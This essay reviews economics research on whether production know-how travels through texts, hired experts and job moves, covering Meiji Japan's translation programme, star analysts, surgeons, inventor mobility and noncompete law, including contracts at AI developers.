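The scientists who lost their journals were already experts. Nineteenth-century Japan is a better test of whether people can learn production methods from text, because the readers there were entrepreneurs and engineers trying to set up industries that their country had never had.

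*Codification, Technology Absorption, and the Globalization of the Industrial Revolution* (Juhász, Sakabe and Weinstein, 2025) counts the technical books in library catalogues for 33 languages. In 1870, 84% of them were in English, French, German or Italian, and only 71 books were in Arabic. Japanese readers had similarly few until their government paid for a large translation programme. Translators first had to invent the vocabulary, because Japanese had no words for things like the telegraph. They built new terms from Chinese characters that literate Japanese people already knew, so "telegraph" became "electric message". The government published dictionaries to standardise the terms. The national library's stock of technical books in Japanese grew from 706 in 1880 to 2,823 in 1890.

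Exports changed soon afterwards. Manufactured goods had made up about a quarter of Japan's exports from 1868 to 1883, then tripled their share by 1896. Many other things were changing in Japan, so Juhász and colleagues asked whether exports grew fastest in the industries that had most to learn from the new books. They estimated this by comparing the language of 460 English technical manuals, sorted by industry, with the language of summaries of British patents from 1780 to 1852:

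relevance = (P · M) / (‖P‖ × ‖M‖)

P is a list of numbers showing how often each word or two-word phrase appears in the patents, and M is the same list for one industry's manuals. Terms that appear in most of the documents count for less. The result is 0 if the two sets of texts share no terms and 1 if they use the same terms in the same proportions. Textile yarn scored 0.146, while raw materials such as lead and spices scored about 0.01 or less. The measure ignores which books the Japanese translated, because translators may have favoured industries that were already doing well.

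Between the early 1880s and the late 1900s, exports grew about 12 percentage points a year faster in Japanese industries whose relevance score was one standard deviation higher. Productivity in those industries grew about 1.2 percentage points a year faster. In the other 36 regions, taken together, exports tended to grow more slowly in the high-scoring industries. The timing also supports the case that the books mattered. From 1875 to 1880, Japan's high-scoring industries grew more slowly than the rest. The relationship turned positive around 1890, as Japan's stock of books caught up with Europe's, and was clearly positive by 1895. Free trade had begun in 1858 and the new government had taken power in 1868, so neither explains a change that came decades later.

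The comparison with Europe is weaker than Juhász and colleagues suggest. They report that countries using the four main technical languages followed a pattern like Japan's. But as they define their variables, the coefficient of 0.078 for those countries is relative to the other regions outside Japan, whose coefficient is −0.070. The total for those countries is therefore 0.008, compared with 0.121 for Japan. The early industrialisers may have had little left to learn from old British patents, which would explain a figure near zero, but in that case they provide little evidence that books cause growth.

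Japan's government also hired 2,400 foreigners as instructors or advisers, who provided 9,506 person-years of work. In 1876 their pay came to about 2% of all government spending. A government purchasing agent advised buying "a live machine", meaning a foreign instructor, along with each "dead" one. The government sent students and officials abroad as well. Juhász and colleagues treat these measures as the way Japan acquired the tacit part of the knowledge, and describe books as necessary but not sufficient.

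The instructors complicate the timing argument. Government hiring of foreigners peaked by 1875, well before exports took off, which suggests that the instructors alone were not enough. But the engineers they trained would have reached industry in the 1880s, around the same time as the books. Cotton mills that employed a college-educated engineer were more productive than mills without one, and these engineers had both read the manuals and attended classes.

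Some evidence does show books replacing teachers. Industry and training schools tended to use translations where they had no foreign staff, and large cotton mills taught their workers largely from translated catalogues and instructions by Platt Brothers, a British firm. But China's experience shows that books can do little when other conditions are bad. Its stock of technical books grew from about 1,000 in 1950 to over 30,000 by the early 1960s, yet the country's growth rate did not pick up until after 1976. Juhász and colleagues blame Mao's policies, which is reasonable.

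### Public techniques that still needed people

Some techniques spread unevenly even though anyone could read about them and license them. Stanford licensed the Cohen–Boyer patents on gene splicing to any company that would pay a fairly modest fee, and the 1973 article on the technique had long been in print. But neither the licence nor the article provided someone who could show a company's staff what to do.

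Firms nevertheless took up the technique on a larger scale than a few hundred stars could have supported in person. Zucker and Darby's data include so few joint articles with outside stars that at least three-quarters of the firms must have had none. Some of these firms employed their own stars or worked with stars without publishing, but many must have relied on ordinary graduates who had learned gene splicing at university. This is evidence that firms did not depend on stars permanently, but it doesn't show that they could manage with text alone.

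Permission to use a patent can also take a long time to have an effect. After the First World War, the United States forced the owners of German patents to license them to American firms. Iaria and colleagues cite Petra Moser and Alessandra Voena, who found that this increased patenting by American inventors in the 1930s, more than a decade later. The firms had the legal right and the published patents, so they may have needed that time to learn how to use the inventions.

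Richard Jensen and Marie Thursby surveyed licensing offices at American research universities for *Proofs and Prototypes for Sale* (2001). They found that most of the inventions these offices handled were at too early a stage for a company to develop successfully without the inventor's help. They argued that a licence should therefore give the inventor a reason to keep working, for example by making part of the payment depend on sales.

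This is strong evidence that a published patent is often not enough, but it comes from a selected group of inventions. A company that can use a professor's result straight from a journal doesn't need to buy a licence, unless a patent prevents it from using the result. Needing the inventor also doesn't prove the know-how was tacit, since an unfinished invention needs more research, and the inventor is often the best person to do it.

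New cancer drugs are a more surprising case, because the drug arrives ready-made and doctors can read the trial results. In *The Local Influence of Pioneer Investigators on Technology Adoption* (2018), Leila Agha and David Molitor found that patients were still more likely to get a new drug if they lived in the same region as the lead author of its main clinical trial, though the gap closed within a few years. To account for some regions being quicker to adopt anything new, they compared many drugs whose lead authors worked in different places.

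The doctors elsewhere could already prescribe the drug, so they almost certainly didn't lack a skill that only the lead author could teach. They may have been less sure that the drug would help their patients, or slower to notice the drug. The Glasgow physicists also gained confidence from their visit to Moscow, long before they could reproduce the measurement. If contact mainly helps people trust a result, they will need less contact as evidence from other users accumulates. That fits the gap closing in a few years.

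### What the successful cases have in common

Publications seem to be enough, or nearly enough, when a technique is old and its users are already skilled, can buy standard components, and can quickly tell whether it works. None of these studies tested all four conditions, so the list comes from comparing cases that also differ in other ways.

There is good evidence from Japan that a method's age matters. Firms there were adopting methods that British inventors had patented between 1780 and 1852. Earlier research, which Juhász and colleagues cite, found that countries adopted new technologies an average of 45 years after their invention. By then somebody has usually written a manual, but gene splicing had none until after the codification lag. Age seems to matter much less when people want ideas instead of methods. Scientists before 1914 relied on research from abroad that was only a few years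 old, and their work suffered when that research stopped arriving.

Standard components reduce the know-how a user needs. A doctor can prescribe a cancer drug without making it, and a Japanese mill with British machines could follow the manufacturer's instructions. Chemistry may have gained most from patent libraries because a chemist can often buy the same starting materials as the inventor and make the same substance. Similarly, any competent chemist could make high-temperature superconductors.

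The evidence that a quick test helps is the weakest, because none of the access studies measured it. The argument is that people working from a text will make mistakes and need to notice them. A mill owner can see whether a machine produces usable yarn, but a doctor with a handful of cancer patients can't judge a drug from their progress, and may wait to see what respected colleagues do. Still, a clear result is not enough. Laboratories could not build a TEA laser from the articles, even though they could tell whether one worked.

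Readers were already skilled in nearly all the cases. The best scientists lost the most when foreign journals stopped arriving, large firms with their own researchers made more use of university work, and Japan had 90.6% of boys in elementary school by 1890. This skill, which is part of what economists call absorptive capacity, lets people do without the original inventor, but they usually acquire it from a teacher. Japan's Imperial College of Engineering taught its students in English from the manuals of the Glasgow engineer William Rankine, and Henry Dyer, who ran the college, had been Rankine's student.

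## Why do some hires pass on their know-how and others not?

A company that hires an expert, like one that buys a manual, needs people who can understand the new knowledge. Singh and Agrawal's results suggest that a company can gain an expert's work while her new colleagues learn little. Economists have looked for the reasons in what the company's staff already know, what the recruit knows, and the people she leaves behind.

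### What the firm must already know

In *Absorptive Capacity*, Cohen and Levinthal (1990) gave the standard account of a firm's ability to use outside knowledge. They argue that this ability depends largely on what the firm already knows about related subjects. They start from the psychological finding that people remember new things by linking them to things they already know, so students who had learned the programming language Pascal picked up LISP much more effectively than students who started with LISP.

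A firm builds this capacity partly by training its staff, but mostly as a by-product of its own research and manufacturing. Research therefore does two jobs, since it produces new knowledge and also makes other people's knowledge usable. Cohen and Levinthal's model puts this in an equation, which in simplified notation is:

z = M + γ(θS + T)

Here z is what the firm adds to its knowledge, M is its own research spending, S is its rivals' research, θ is the share of their research that leaks out, and T is knowledge from universities and government laboratories. The term γ is the firm's absorptive capacity, which lies between 0 and 1 and rises with M. A firm with a γ of 0 gains nothing from outside, however much leaks out. The harder the outside knowledge is to learn, the more γ depends on the firm's own research.

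Cohen and Levinthal thought that hiring would give a firm this capacity only to a limited extent, for two reasons. First, the recruit's colleagues have to understand her. Many research groups rely on a "gatekeeper", who keeps up with outside developments and explains them to the rest, but this fails if the others lack the background to follow. Second, the recruit has to learn about the firm, including its products, its procedures and who knows what. Much of this is tacit, and she can learn it only by working there. They cite a 1982 study by Lee and Allen, which found considerable delays before new technical staff were fully integrated, particularly in product and process development.

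Colleagues can also have too much in common. People who share a specialised language talk to each other easily but may stop taking in ideas from elsewhere, which is known as the not-invented-here syndrome. Cohen and Levinthal suggest that this could explain why project groups in another study communicated less with outsiders the longer their members had been together. A firm does best when its people's knowledge overlaps enough for them to understand one another but differs enough for them to learn from one another.

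In the extreme case, which Cohen and Levinthal call lockout, a firm that stops investing in a fast-moving field can no longer judge developments there. It sees no reason to invest again, catching up costs more every year, and it may not even know whom to hire.

Their statistical test was about how much firms spend on research in industries where learning is harder or easier, so their claims about recruits rest mainly on argument and on the delays that Lee and Allen observed.

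### When colleagues learn from a recruit

Studies of hiring give this theory mixed support. Song, Almeida and Wu found that semiconductor engineers who changed jobs built on their previous firms' ideas. Hiring was especially useful to firms entering new and distant areas of technology, while firms that kept building on their own earlier inventions learned less. Almeida and two other colleagues found that start-ups became less effective at learning from recruits as the companies grew.

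Studies find that firms learn more from recruits in fields distant from their own. Absorptive capacity alone would predict the opposite, since a firm has less related knowledge in a distant field. One explanation is that a recruit in a familiar field mostly knows what her colleagues already know, while in a new field she has more to add and fewer habits get in her way. But these studies count citations, and the recruit makes many of those herself, so a firm entering a new field may be leaving the work to her rather than learning from her.

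*Learning by Hiring* (Slavova, Fosfuri and De Castro, 2016) describes a case, studied by Zucker and Darby, in which a large drug company transformed its technology mainly by hiring many scientists with biotechnology backgrounds. The recruits could talk to one another, so the company did not have to rely on its existing staff to understand them.

Slavova and her co-authors studied how much newcomers affect the work of existing staff in 94 American university chemical engineering departments. They recorded every arrival and departure, which avoids the gaps left by tracking people through patents. Newcomers improved the research performance of existing staff more if those staff had joined fairly recently. The benefit was also larger in departments whose members already worked together a lot, and smaller in departments whose expertise was spread over many subjects. The last result suggests that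 overlapping knowledge matters more than variety for learning from a colleague.

However, the newcomers may not have taught anyone anything. Slavova and colleagues also propose social comparison, in which professors work harder because a productive new colleague makes them look at their own record. Publication counts cannot separate extra effort from new know-how. The result for recent arrivals does fit Waldinger's finding that established German professors lost little when eminent colleagues were dismissed, while doctoral students suffered. People seem to depend most on those around them when they are still settling into their work.

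A newcomer can also make things worse for existing staff. Matteo Prato and Fabrizio Ferraro studied banks that hired star financial analysts and found, according to a summary by the business school IESE, that on balance these hires did not help the analysts already there perform better. They proposed that lower-status colleagues lose resources to the star. When a company takes money and assistants from an expert's colleagues to support her, they have little reason to learn from her and less time to do it.

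### Which inventors do other firms hire?

Firms presumably try to hire people whose know-how will survive the move. If so, the inventors who leave should differ from those who stay. Palomeras and Melero (2010), in *Markets for Inventors*, tested this with 1,264 inventors who patented at IBM between 1970 and 1999. They used the sequence of each inventor's patents to identify 147 (12%) who moved to another firm. They left out moves to companies founded by former IBM employees, because those inventors were probably pursuing a business idea and no existing firm was trying to learn from them.

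The study measured the quality of an inventor's work by how often later patents cited it, and used the number of co-inventors as a sign of how much the inventor's know-how depended on other people's. An average inventor had about a 1.8% chance of leaving between one patent and the next. The study reports that doubling the citations raised this by about 0.9 percentage points, while doubling the number of co-inventors lowered it by about 0.7 points. These figures are extrapolated from a logarithmic slope, so an actual doubling would probably have a somewhat smaller effect, but both effects would still be large compared with 1.8%.

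Palomeras and Melero concluded that other firms wanted good inventors but avoided those whose know-how was hard to use without their team. They also expected know-how in IBM's core technologies to be harder to use elsewhere, because IBM had built its procedures around that work. They expected an exception in fields that IBM dominated, where few outsiders had the knowledge. The evidence for these predictions is weaker. Core inventors were less likely to leave in fields that IBM did not dominate, but that estimate is significant only at the 10% level. In the fields it dominated, they were no more likely to leave than other inventors.

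The main results have other possible explanations. Other companies can easily notice an inventor with highly cited patents, but they find it harder to judge one who shares every patent with several people. Palomeras and Melero accept that firms may therefore be hiring for proven ability rather than particular know-how. IBM's later patents were also less likely to build on the work of inventors who left, so some inventors may have left because the company had lost interest in their projects.

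The study covers one company, which had a policy of lifetime employment until 1992, and it shows who left but not what their new employers learned. Palomeras and Melero infer that a company can make its inventors harder to poach by having them work in larger teams, even larger than would otherwise be efficient. A rival would then have to hire several people to get what it wants.

### Do star performers stay stars?

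If know-how belongs partly to a team or a firm, people should do worse after leaving it. Groysberg, Nanda and Nohria tested this in *The Risky Business of Hiring Stars* (2004) with stock analysts at American investment banks. An analyst follows the companies in one industry and advises professional investors on their shares. Analysts suit the question because those who changed employer kept the same industry and largely the same clients, and they rarely had to move house, since most worked in New York. 85% of the people the researchers interviewed on Wall Street believed that an analyst's performance did not depend on the bank.

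Every year, the magazine *Institutional Investor* asks money managers to rate analysts and names a first, second, third and runner-up in each industry. Groysberg and his colleagues counted anyone named between 1988 and 1996 as a star, which gave them 1,052 analysts at 78 banks. When stars changed banks, 46% did poorly in the following year. Performance fell by about 20% on average and had not recovered five years later.

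The size of the fall depended on the destination. The researchers separated the six largest banks, which gave analysts far more resources, from the other 72:

| Type of move | Share of moves | What happened to performance |
|---|---|---|
| Between banks with similar resources | 57% | Fell for two years, then matched that of analysts who had stayed put |
| From one of the six largest banks to a smaller one | 25% | Fell most |
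| From a smaller bank to one of the six largest | 18% | Often did not fall, but did not improve either |

*Can They Take It With Them?* (Groysberg, Lee and Nanda, 2008) reports the same pattern and also finds that stars who moved with colleagues showed no significant decline in performance in the short or long run. Stars who moved alone were among those whose performance fell the most. According to the 2004 article, such groups included salespeople and traders as well as other analysts.

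An analyst's performance can fall after a move even if no know-how was lost. Someone at the top of a ranking can only go down, and banks may hire analysts after an unusually good year that would not have lasted. These effects cannot fully explain the fall, because analysts who moved to a stronger bank did not decline, but they could exaggerate the average decline. The analysts who could bring a team along may also have been the strongest to begin with.

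The rankings are also a doubtful measure of know-how. Money managers rate an analyst's accessibility, service and written reports as well as her choice of shares, and the magazine gives more weight to the votes of larger investors. A bank with a good sales force can therefore raise an analyst's rank without making her any better at analysis. One star who left Merrill Lynch for a smaller bank said he had spent three days getting information that his former assistant could have obtained in under an hour. He still knew how to analyse a company but no longer had the help. Some of what the researchers call firm-specific skill is access to resources, which a new employer could buy.

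The purpose of the hire matters too. *Hiring Stars and Their Colleagues* (Groysberg and Lee, 2009) found that stars' performance declined only briefly if a bank hired them to strengthen something it already did. The performance of stars hired to start a new activity declined in both the short and long term, although bringing colleagues along preserved some of it. This is close to what Cohen and Levinthal would predict, since a bank already active in an industry has people who can understand and support the newcomer.

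It also seems to conflict with the finding that semiconductor firms gained most from recruits in distant fields, but the two studies measured different things. A firm entering a new field starts from very little, so it can learn a lot from a recruit even if she is doing worse than she did in her old job.

In their 2004 article, Groysberg and colleagues report that a bank's share price fell by 0.74% on average when it announced it had hired a star, which cost shareholders about $24 million each time. They suggest that investors thought the banks were overpaying and took one expensive hire as a sign of more to come. The fall is therefore better evidence about the price of stars than about what they knew.

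### Know-how that belongs to a team

Heart surgeons provide a cleaner test because many of them operate at more than one hospital in the same period. In *The Firm Specificity of Individual Performance* (2006), Robert Huckman and Gary Pisano compared the death rates of the same surgeon's patients at different hospitals, adjusting for how ill the patients were. A surgeon's results at a hospital improved with the number of operations he had recently done there, but not significantly with the number he had done elsewhere.

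A surgeon takes his general skill to every hospital where he operates, so if practice had improved only that skill, operations at one hospital should have helped his patients at the others. Some of what he gained was probably familiarity with a particular hospital's staff, equipment and routines. The comparison also avoids the main difficulty with the analysts, because the surgeon is not changing jobs and his results are not measured from a peak. Busy hospitals may have better nurses or attract more surgeons, but that would not explain why a surgeon's own recent practice mattered only where he had done it. Huckman and Pisano had only preliminary evidence on what the familiarity consisted of.

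Xavier Jaravel, Neviana Petkova and Alex Bell linked American patents to tax records for 1996 to 2012 and followed inventors whose co-inventor had died early (*Team-Specific Capital and Innovation*, 2018). Eight years after the death, the survivors were earning about 4% less than they otherwise would have, and their patents, weighted by citations, were down by about 15%. The researchers ruled out disruption to the firm as the main cause. The loss was concentrated in teams that had worked closely together, and they concluded that a partnership becomes more valuable as the partners gain experience of each other.

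Neither the survivor nor her employer chose to end the collaboration here, so this is the strongest evidence that pairs of people can know how to do things that neither could do as well with someone else. Most of these inventors were not stars, unlike the scientists whose deaths opened a field to outsiders. The survivor lost both the dead partner's own knowledge and whatever the two had built up together, and we can't tell from the total how much of the loss comes from each.

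Both studies imply that an expert's past results overstate what she can do when she first joins a new firm. The shortfall should be small for someone who worked mostly alone and larger for someone from a close team. It may also be temporary, because a new team can build up its own experience. The analysts who moved between similar banks seem to have done this within two years.

### Do firms become more productive?

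Government registers let economists follow every employee from firm to firm, including the great majority who never patent or appear in a ranking. Andrey Stoyanov and Nikolay Zubanov did this for Danish manufacturing in *Productivity Spillovers across Firms through Worker Mobility* (2012). Firms that hired from more productive firms became more productive a year later. For an average firm, the gain was about 0.35% a year. It was larger when the recruits were better educated or more skilled, or had spent longer at the previous firm, and it lasted for several years.

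The link with time spent at the previous firm suggests that recruits brought something they had learned there. But a firm that is about to improve may find it easier to attract people from the best employers, and statistical adjustments cannot fully rule that out.

*Does the Mobility of R&D Labor Increase Innovation?* (2015), by Ulrich Kaiser, Hans Christian Kongsted and Thomas Rønde, studied Danish firms that did research, using data for 1999 to 2004. It found that firms patented more after research workers joined them, and that the effect was strongest when the recruits came from firms that also patented. Firms that lost workers to other patenting firms also patented more afterwards. This could be because former colleagues stay in touch, as Agrawal and his co-authors had suggested for inventors who moved between cities.

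The recruit's role in the new firm may also matter. In *Is Inter-Firm Labor Mobility a Channel of Knowledge Spillovers?* (2009), Mika Maliranta, Pierre Mohnen and Petri Rouvinen used linked records of Finnish firms and their employees. They found that productivity and profits rose when firms hired people who had worked in research elsewhere and gave them jobs outside research. They suggest that these recruits brought solutions the new firm could copy without much further research.

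This reading is plausible, and it would mean that know-how has the fastest effect when it reaches the people who make the product. A recruit in the research department might contribute just as much, but the effect would take longer to appear because new projects take years to affect sales. A researcher who moves into production or management may also be unusually able, and some of the gain would then come from her own ability rather than her former employer's methods.

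### How strong is the support for each condition?

The best-supported answer is that know-how moves less well when it depends on particular colleagues. Studies of analysts, surgeons and inventors all support this, and they have different weaknesses, so a single flaw is unlikely to explain all the results. The studies don't settle what is lost in a move. Analysts may lose largely resources, while co-inventors seem to lose experience of working together.

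Cohen and Levinthal's claim that a firm needs related knowledge of its own has broad but less direct support. It fits the findings on chemical engineers, on analysts hired to strengthen existing work, and on biotechnology firms whose own scientists published with star scientists, but none of these studies measured what the firm's staff knew before the recruit came. The evidence that entrenched habits reduce learning comes mainly from patent citations in high-technology industries and has the usual weaknesses of citation data.

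The evidence that a whole team keeps its performance when it moves together comes only from analysts, in closely related studies by the same researchers. Only the Finnish data support placing researchers outside the research department, and only the data on chemical engineers show that recently hired staff gain more from a newcomer than long-serving staff do.

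## How do noncompete agreements and secrecy change the flow?

An employer can use the law to keep know-how from leaving, in addition to relying on large teams as Palomeras and Melero suggested. Trade secret law stops a former employee from using certain information, and a noncompete agreement stops her from taking certain jobs.

As Gilson (1999) explains in *The Legal Infrastructure of High Technology Industrial Districts*, most American states define a trade secret as information that is valuable because competitors do not know it, and that its owner makes a reasonable effort to keep secret. Someone who changes jobs may take her general skills and industry knowledge with her, but not her old employer's secrets. Tacit know-how is hard to sort into these categories. The old employer also has to prove that the new one is using the secret, but usually cannot see what goes on there.

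Breaches of a nondisclosure agreement, in which an employee promises not to pass on confidential information, are also hard to detect. Marx and Fleming, in *Non-compete Agreements*, point out that it is much easier to find out where somebody works than what she is telling her new colleagues. A noncompete, which typically lasts one or two years, therefore protects secrets better. But it also restricts the use of know-how that the employer did nothing to produce. A speech recognition specialist with a doctorate and 20 years' experience, who ended up doing data entry because of her noncompete, told Marx that her last employer had added perhaps 2% to what she knew.

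Some American courts have let employers stop an employee from taking a new job, reasoning that she would "inevitably disclose" their secrets there. Gilson warned that this could in effect let judges impose noncompetes through trade secret law.

Noncompetes are common among people who do research. Reinmuth and Rockall (2024), in *Innovation through Labor Mobility*, report that in one American survey, nearly half of the managers, engineers, scientists and similar staff in professional industries said they had one. Many have little chance to bargain over it. Of the engineers Marx surveyed, barely three in ten learned of the noncompete when they received the job offer, and nearly half saw it on or after their first day.

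The usual defence of these agreements is Arrow's point that spillovers weaken the incentive to invent. A firm also has less reason to show its best methods to staff who may leave. But people who change firms spread ideas, and employees have less reason to acquire a skill they cannot use elsewhere. Which effect is larger depends on how much firms learn from one another's former staff.

### Why Silicon Valley overtook Boston

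In 1965 the area around Route 128, the ring road outside Boston, had about three times as many technology jobs as Silicon Valley. By 1975 Silicon Valley was about 15% ahead, and over the next 15 years it added three times as many technology jobs as Route 128. In *Regional Advantage* (1994), the political scientist AnnaLee Saxenian explained the reversal by how people worked in each region. In the 1970s, staff turnover at Silicon Valley's electronics firms averaged more than 35% a year. Engineers moved between competitors, suppliers and start-ups, and took what they had learned with them. On Route 128, engineers expected to stay with one company, which made most of its parts itself, so what they learned stayed there too. Saxenian attributed the difference to culture.

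Gilson thought this explanation did not account for why the cultures differed. Massachusetts courts enforced noncompetes, but California courts did not, because of a statute from the 1870s. Lawmakers passed it while trying to combine Spanish, Mexican and English law into one legal system, and could not have had the electronics industry in mind.

He argued that the accident was useful because firms could not have reached the same result by agreement. Each firm wants to recruit freely from its neighbours while keeping its own people. If the law had allowed noncompetes, all the firms would have used them and lost the benefit of one another's ideas. Early Silicon Valley firms did sue people who left. Providence Business News' *Noncompete-clause tyranny* quotes Saxenian's finding that these suits "proved inconclusive or protracted", after which most firms accepted high turnover as part of doing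 business. Data General, on Route 128, repeatedly sued competitors and former employees.

Two regions can differ in many ways, so this comparison cannot show that the law was responsible. Michigan also refused to enforce noncompetes from 1905 to 1985. Detroit's car industry, which some 500 firms entered before 1915, resembled Silicon Valley for a while, but it did not stay that way even with the law in place. Gilson himself doubted that other states could repeat California's success by copying its rule.

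Fallick, Fleischman and Rebitzer (2006), in *Job-Hopping in Silicon Valley*, used monthly data from a national survey of workers to test whether California's refusal to enforce noncompetes explains Silicon Valley's high job mobility. College-educated men in Silicon Valley's computer industry changed employers more often than those in computer clusters outside California. Mobility was about as high in California's other computer clusters, which suggests that the state's law matters as well as the region's culture. But outside the computer industry, Californians changed employers no more often than workers elsewhere, even though the same law covered them.

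Fallick and his co-authors argue that frequent moves are useful only in some industries. Computer makers can combine parts from different firms, so when nobody knows which design will work, many firms can try, and people can then move to the one that succeeds. In most other industries, Rebitzer says in the newspaper column *In Silicon Valley, Job Hopping Contributes to Innovation*, it is easier to design special-purpose parts that fit together. A ban on noncompetes in those industries would let people move without giving them much reason to. Fallick and his co-authors also acknowledged having no direct evidence that the law, rather than something else about California, explained the difference.

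### Michigan's accident

Michigan offers a better test because it changed its law without intending to affect engineers. On 27 March 1985, the legislature replaced its old competition statutes and in doing so repealed the 1905 ban on noncompetes. In *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Noncompete Experiment*, Marx, Strumsky and Fleming (2008) found no mention of noncompetes in more than twenty pages of official analysis of the bill. A Michigan lawyer told them, "We backed our way into it." Lawyers noticed the repeal within months and told their clients, and in 1987 the legislature confirmed that courts could enforce reasonable noncompetes.

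Marx and his co-authors compared inventors who had patented in Michigan before it began enforcing noncompetes with inventors in ten states that did not enforce them, including California, Connecticut and Minnesota. They used patents to track job moves among 98,468 inventors. After allowing for the car industry's troubles, the 2008 draft estimated that Michigan inventors outside that industry became 19.8% less likely to move, relative to those elsewhere. Marx and Fleming's later summary puts the fall at 8.1%, so the direction of the effect is much better established than its size. Mobility fell most among inventors with skills specific to their firm or to a narrow technical field.

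Mobility among Michigan's inventors levelled off in the 1980s while it kept rising in the other states, so the estimate depends on whether Michigan would otherwise have followed them. Those states included California, where the technology industry was growing fast. Mobility in Michigan jumped in the late 1990s. One of the lawyers thought that judges had grown tired of noncompetes by then, and that employers had realised that the agreements that helped them keep their own staff also kept them from hiring other companies' staff.

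Employers do not have to go to court for a noncompete to work. Marx interviewed 52 patent holders in speech recognition and found that a quarter of those who had signed a noncompete and then changed jobs had left the industry. None of those who left had been sued, but they acted on what they thought might happen.

Some inventors left the state instead. Marx, Fleming and the economist Jasjit Singh found that after 1985 more inventors moved from Michigan to states that did not enforce noncompetes, even excluding moves to California. The most productive inventors were especially likely to go. Know-how that a noncompete kept from local rivals could therefore still reach firms elsewhere.

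### Do noncompetes increase or reduce invention?

Reinmuth and Rockall found that after an average-sized increase in how easily employers could enforce noncompetes, patenting fell by 13% and moves by inventors within the state fell by 22%. Patenting could have risen even though people moved less, because noncompetes may give firms more reason to do research. The study scored each state's enforceability using seven questions about the law, then compared patenting in states where the law changed with patenting in states where it stayed the same. It used 26 changes between 1991 and 2016, many of them sudden court rulings.

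*Innovation, Inventor Mobility, and the Enforceability of Noncompete Agreements* (Johnson, Lipsitz and Pei, 2023) also found that stricter enforcement reduced patenting. Reinmuth and Rockall report its estimate as 16% to 19% fewer patents over ten years, weighted by later citations. They also cite a third study, by He, which found a 33% fall in the value of firms' patents relative to their assets. The three studies draw on many of the same changes in state law, so together they are weaker evidence than three independent studies would be.

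Patent counts may also be a misleading measure of invention. *Scientific Labor Mobility, Market Value, and Knowledge Flows* (Dindaroğlu, 2014) describes a model by Kim and Marschke in which a firm patents more when its scientists are more likely to leave with an invention, because a patent still protects the firm after they go. When noncompetes become easier to enforce, the firm can keep more inventions secret, so patents fall even if invention does not.

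Reinmuth and Rockall, and Johnson and his co-authors, checked whether firms were inventing as much but patenting less, and both concluded that invention itself had fallen. A ProMarket summary of such research adds that patenting fell by 32% in young fields of technology, compared with about 13% in older ones, and by about 21% when patents that cite fewer earlier inventions counted for more. We would expect the opposite if firms had only stopped filing unimportant patents. But a firm could also keep its most original ideas secret, so these figures do not settle whether invention fell.

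Studies have reached different conclusions about whether firms do more research when noncompetes are enforced. Johnson, Lipsitz and Pei found that stricter enforcement increased research spending, as defenders of noncompetes predict. Mark Garmaise had earlier found less research spending among listed companies in states that enforced noncompetes, and Jessica Jeffers found that enforcement led firms to invest more in physical assets but not in research. If Johnson and his co-authors are right, firms under stricter enforcement spend more on research but get fewer patents from it. Johnson and his co-authors think this is because the firms learn less from one another.

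The evidence from Michigan for a fall in patenting is weaker. In the 2008 draft, the state's patenting did not visibly change after 1985. It began to fall behind the comparison states only in 1995, partly because patenting in California was rising fast.

Research on new firms is also divided. Reinmuth and Rockall found that noncompete enforcement had no significant effect on applications to start a business, while several studies they cite found that it reduced the number of companies founded by departing employees. Reinmuth and Rockall therefore suspect that patenting falls mainly because fewer people carry ideas between firms. The drop in moves fits this explanation, but they reached it largely by ruling out new firms as the cause. Employees who have less to gain from their skills may also put less effort into developing them, which would reduce both moves and inventions.

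Noncompetes also affect people who have not signed them. Johnson, Lavetti and Lipsitz (2025), in *The Labor Market Effects of Legal Restrictions on Worker Mobility*, found that stricter enforcement lowered earnings and job mobility, including for workers across the state border. Economists who use neighbouring states as a comparison may therefore underestimate the effect.

### Other ways to hold on to know-how

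A firm can sue a former employee or the company that hired her, but suing can damage the firm's own reputation. Dindaroğlu cites Carr and Gorman, who found that share prices fell at firms that sued former employees over trade secrets. The legal scholar Alan Hyde adds that good candidates avoid employers who might later restrict their careers. Large companies can afford lawsuits more easily than start-ups, and people worried about being sued may prefer an employer that can defend them. This may be why inventors who changed jobs in Michigan after 1985 were considerably more likely to join larger firms.

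Instead of using noncompetes, firms can pay people to stay. They may recover some of the cost in advance, since research on Norwegian engineers found that they accepted lower wages early in their careers in return for what they learned. A noncompete makes it cheaper to keep people because it removes their best outside offers. Garmaise found that executives in states with stricter enforcement moved less, earned less and received more of their pay as fixed salary. Noncompetes may therefore appeal most to firms whose own offers are weak.

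Firms can also get know-how by buying the whole company. Fleming and two colleagues found that firms became significantly more likely to buy Michigan companies after 1985. They suggest this was because buyers could be more confident that the staff would stay.

Some firms do not need such defences. Dindaroğlu compared the stock market value of American manufacturers with how often scientists and engineers changed jobs in their industry and state. More mobility raised a firm's value if its neighbours did a lot of related research and lowered it if they did little. It made little difference to firms with an average amount of such research around them. Firms that spent heavily on their own research lost no more from mobility than other firms, which is surprising if mobility mainly lets rivals take the results.

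### The law in 2026

California still refuses to enforce noncompetes against employees, and a statute in force since January 2024 makes them unenforceable there wherever the employee signed. Minnesota, North Dakota and Oklahoma also ban most noncompetes. Other states generally enforce those that their courts consider reasonable, though some exempt low-paid workers.

In April 2024 the Federal Trade Commission voted three to two to ban nearly all noncompetes nationwide. A federal court in Texas set the ban aside that August, before it took effect. In September 2025 the commission abandoned its appeal and said it would pursue individual companies instead. With no general federal ban, the rules still depend on the state.

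British courts enforce a noncompete if it goes no further than the employer needs to protect a legitimate interest, such as its secrets or its clients. In May 2023 the government said it would limit noncompetes to three months, but it never passed the law. The next government published options in November 2025, from a limit on the length of noncompetes to a complete ban. British employers can also use garden leave, in which an employee who has resigned stays on the payroll through a notice period but does no work.

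### Contracts and lawsuits among AI developers

Most leading American AI developers are headquartered in California, where they cannot use noncompetes to stop their researchers from moving from one company to another. Google DeepMind, which is based in London, can use them. In April 2025 Business Insider reported, citing former employees, that some of DeepMind's British staff had paid noncompetes lasting six months or a year. Google said that it used noncompetes selectively to protect its legitimate interests. Because the company pays these people during that time, they lose less income than they would under an ordinary noncompete. The agreement still delays the transfer of what they know, and the field changes so quickly that some of that knowledge will be out of date after a year.

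Vox reported in May 2024 that departing OpenAI employees risked losing equity they had already earned unless they signed an exit agreement promising never to criticise the company, and that they could not mention the promise. After the report, OpenAI said it would not take back anyone's equity and released former employees from the promise. The terms would have discouraged former employees from publicly warning about the company much more than from using their skills at a competitor.

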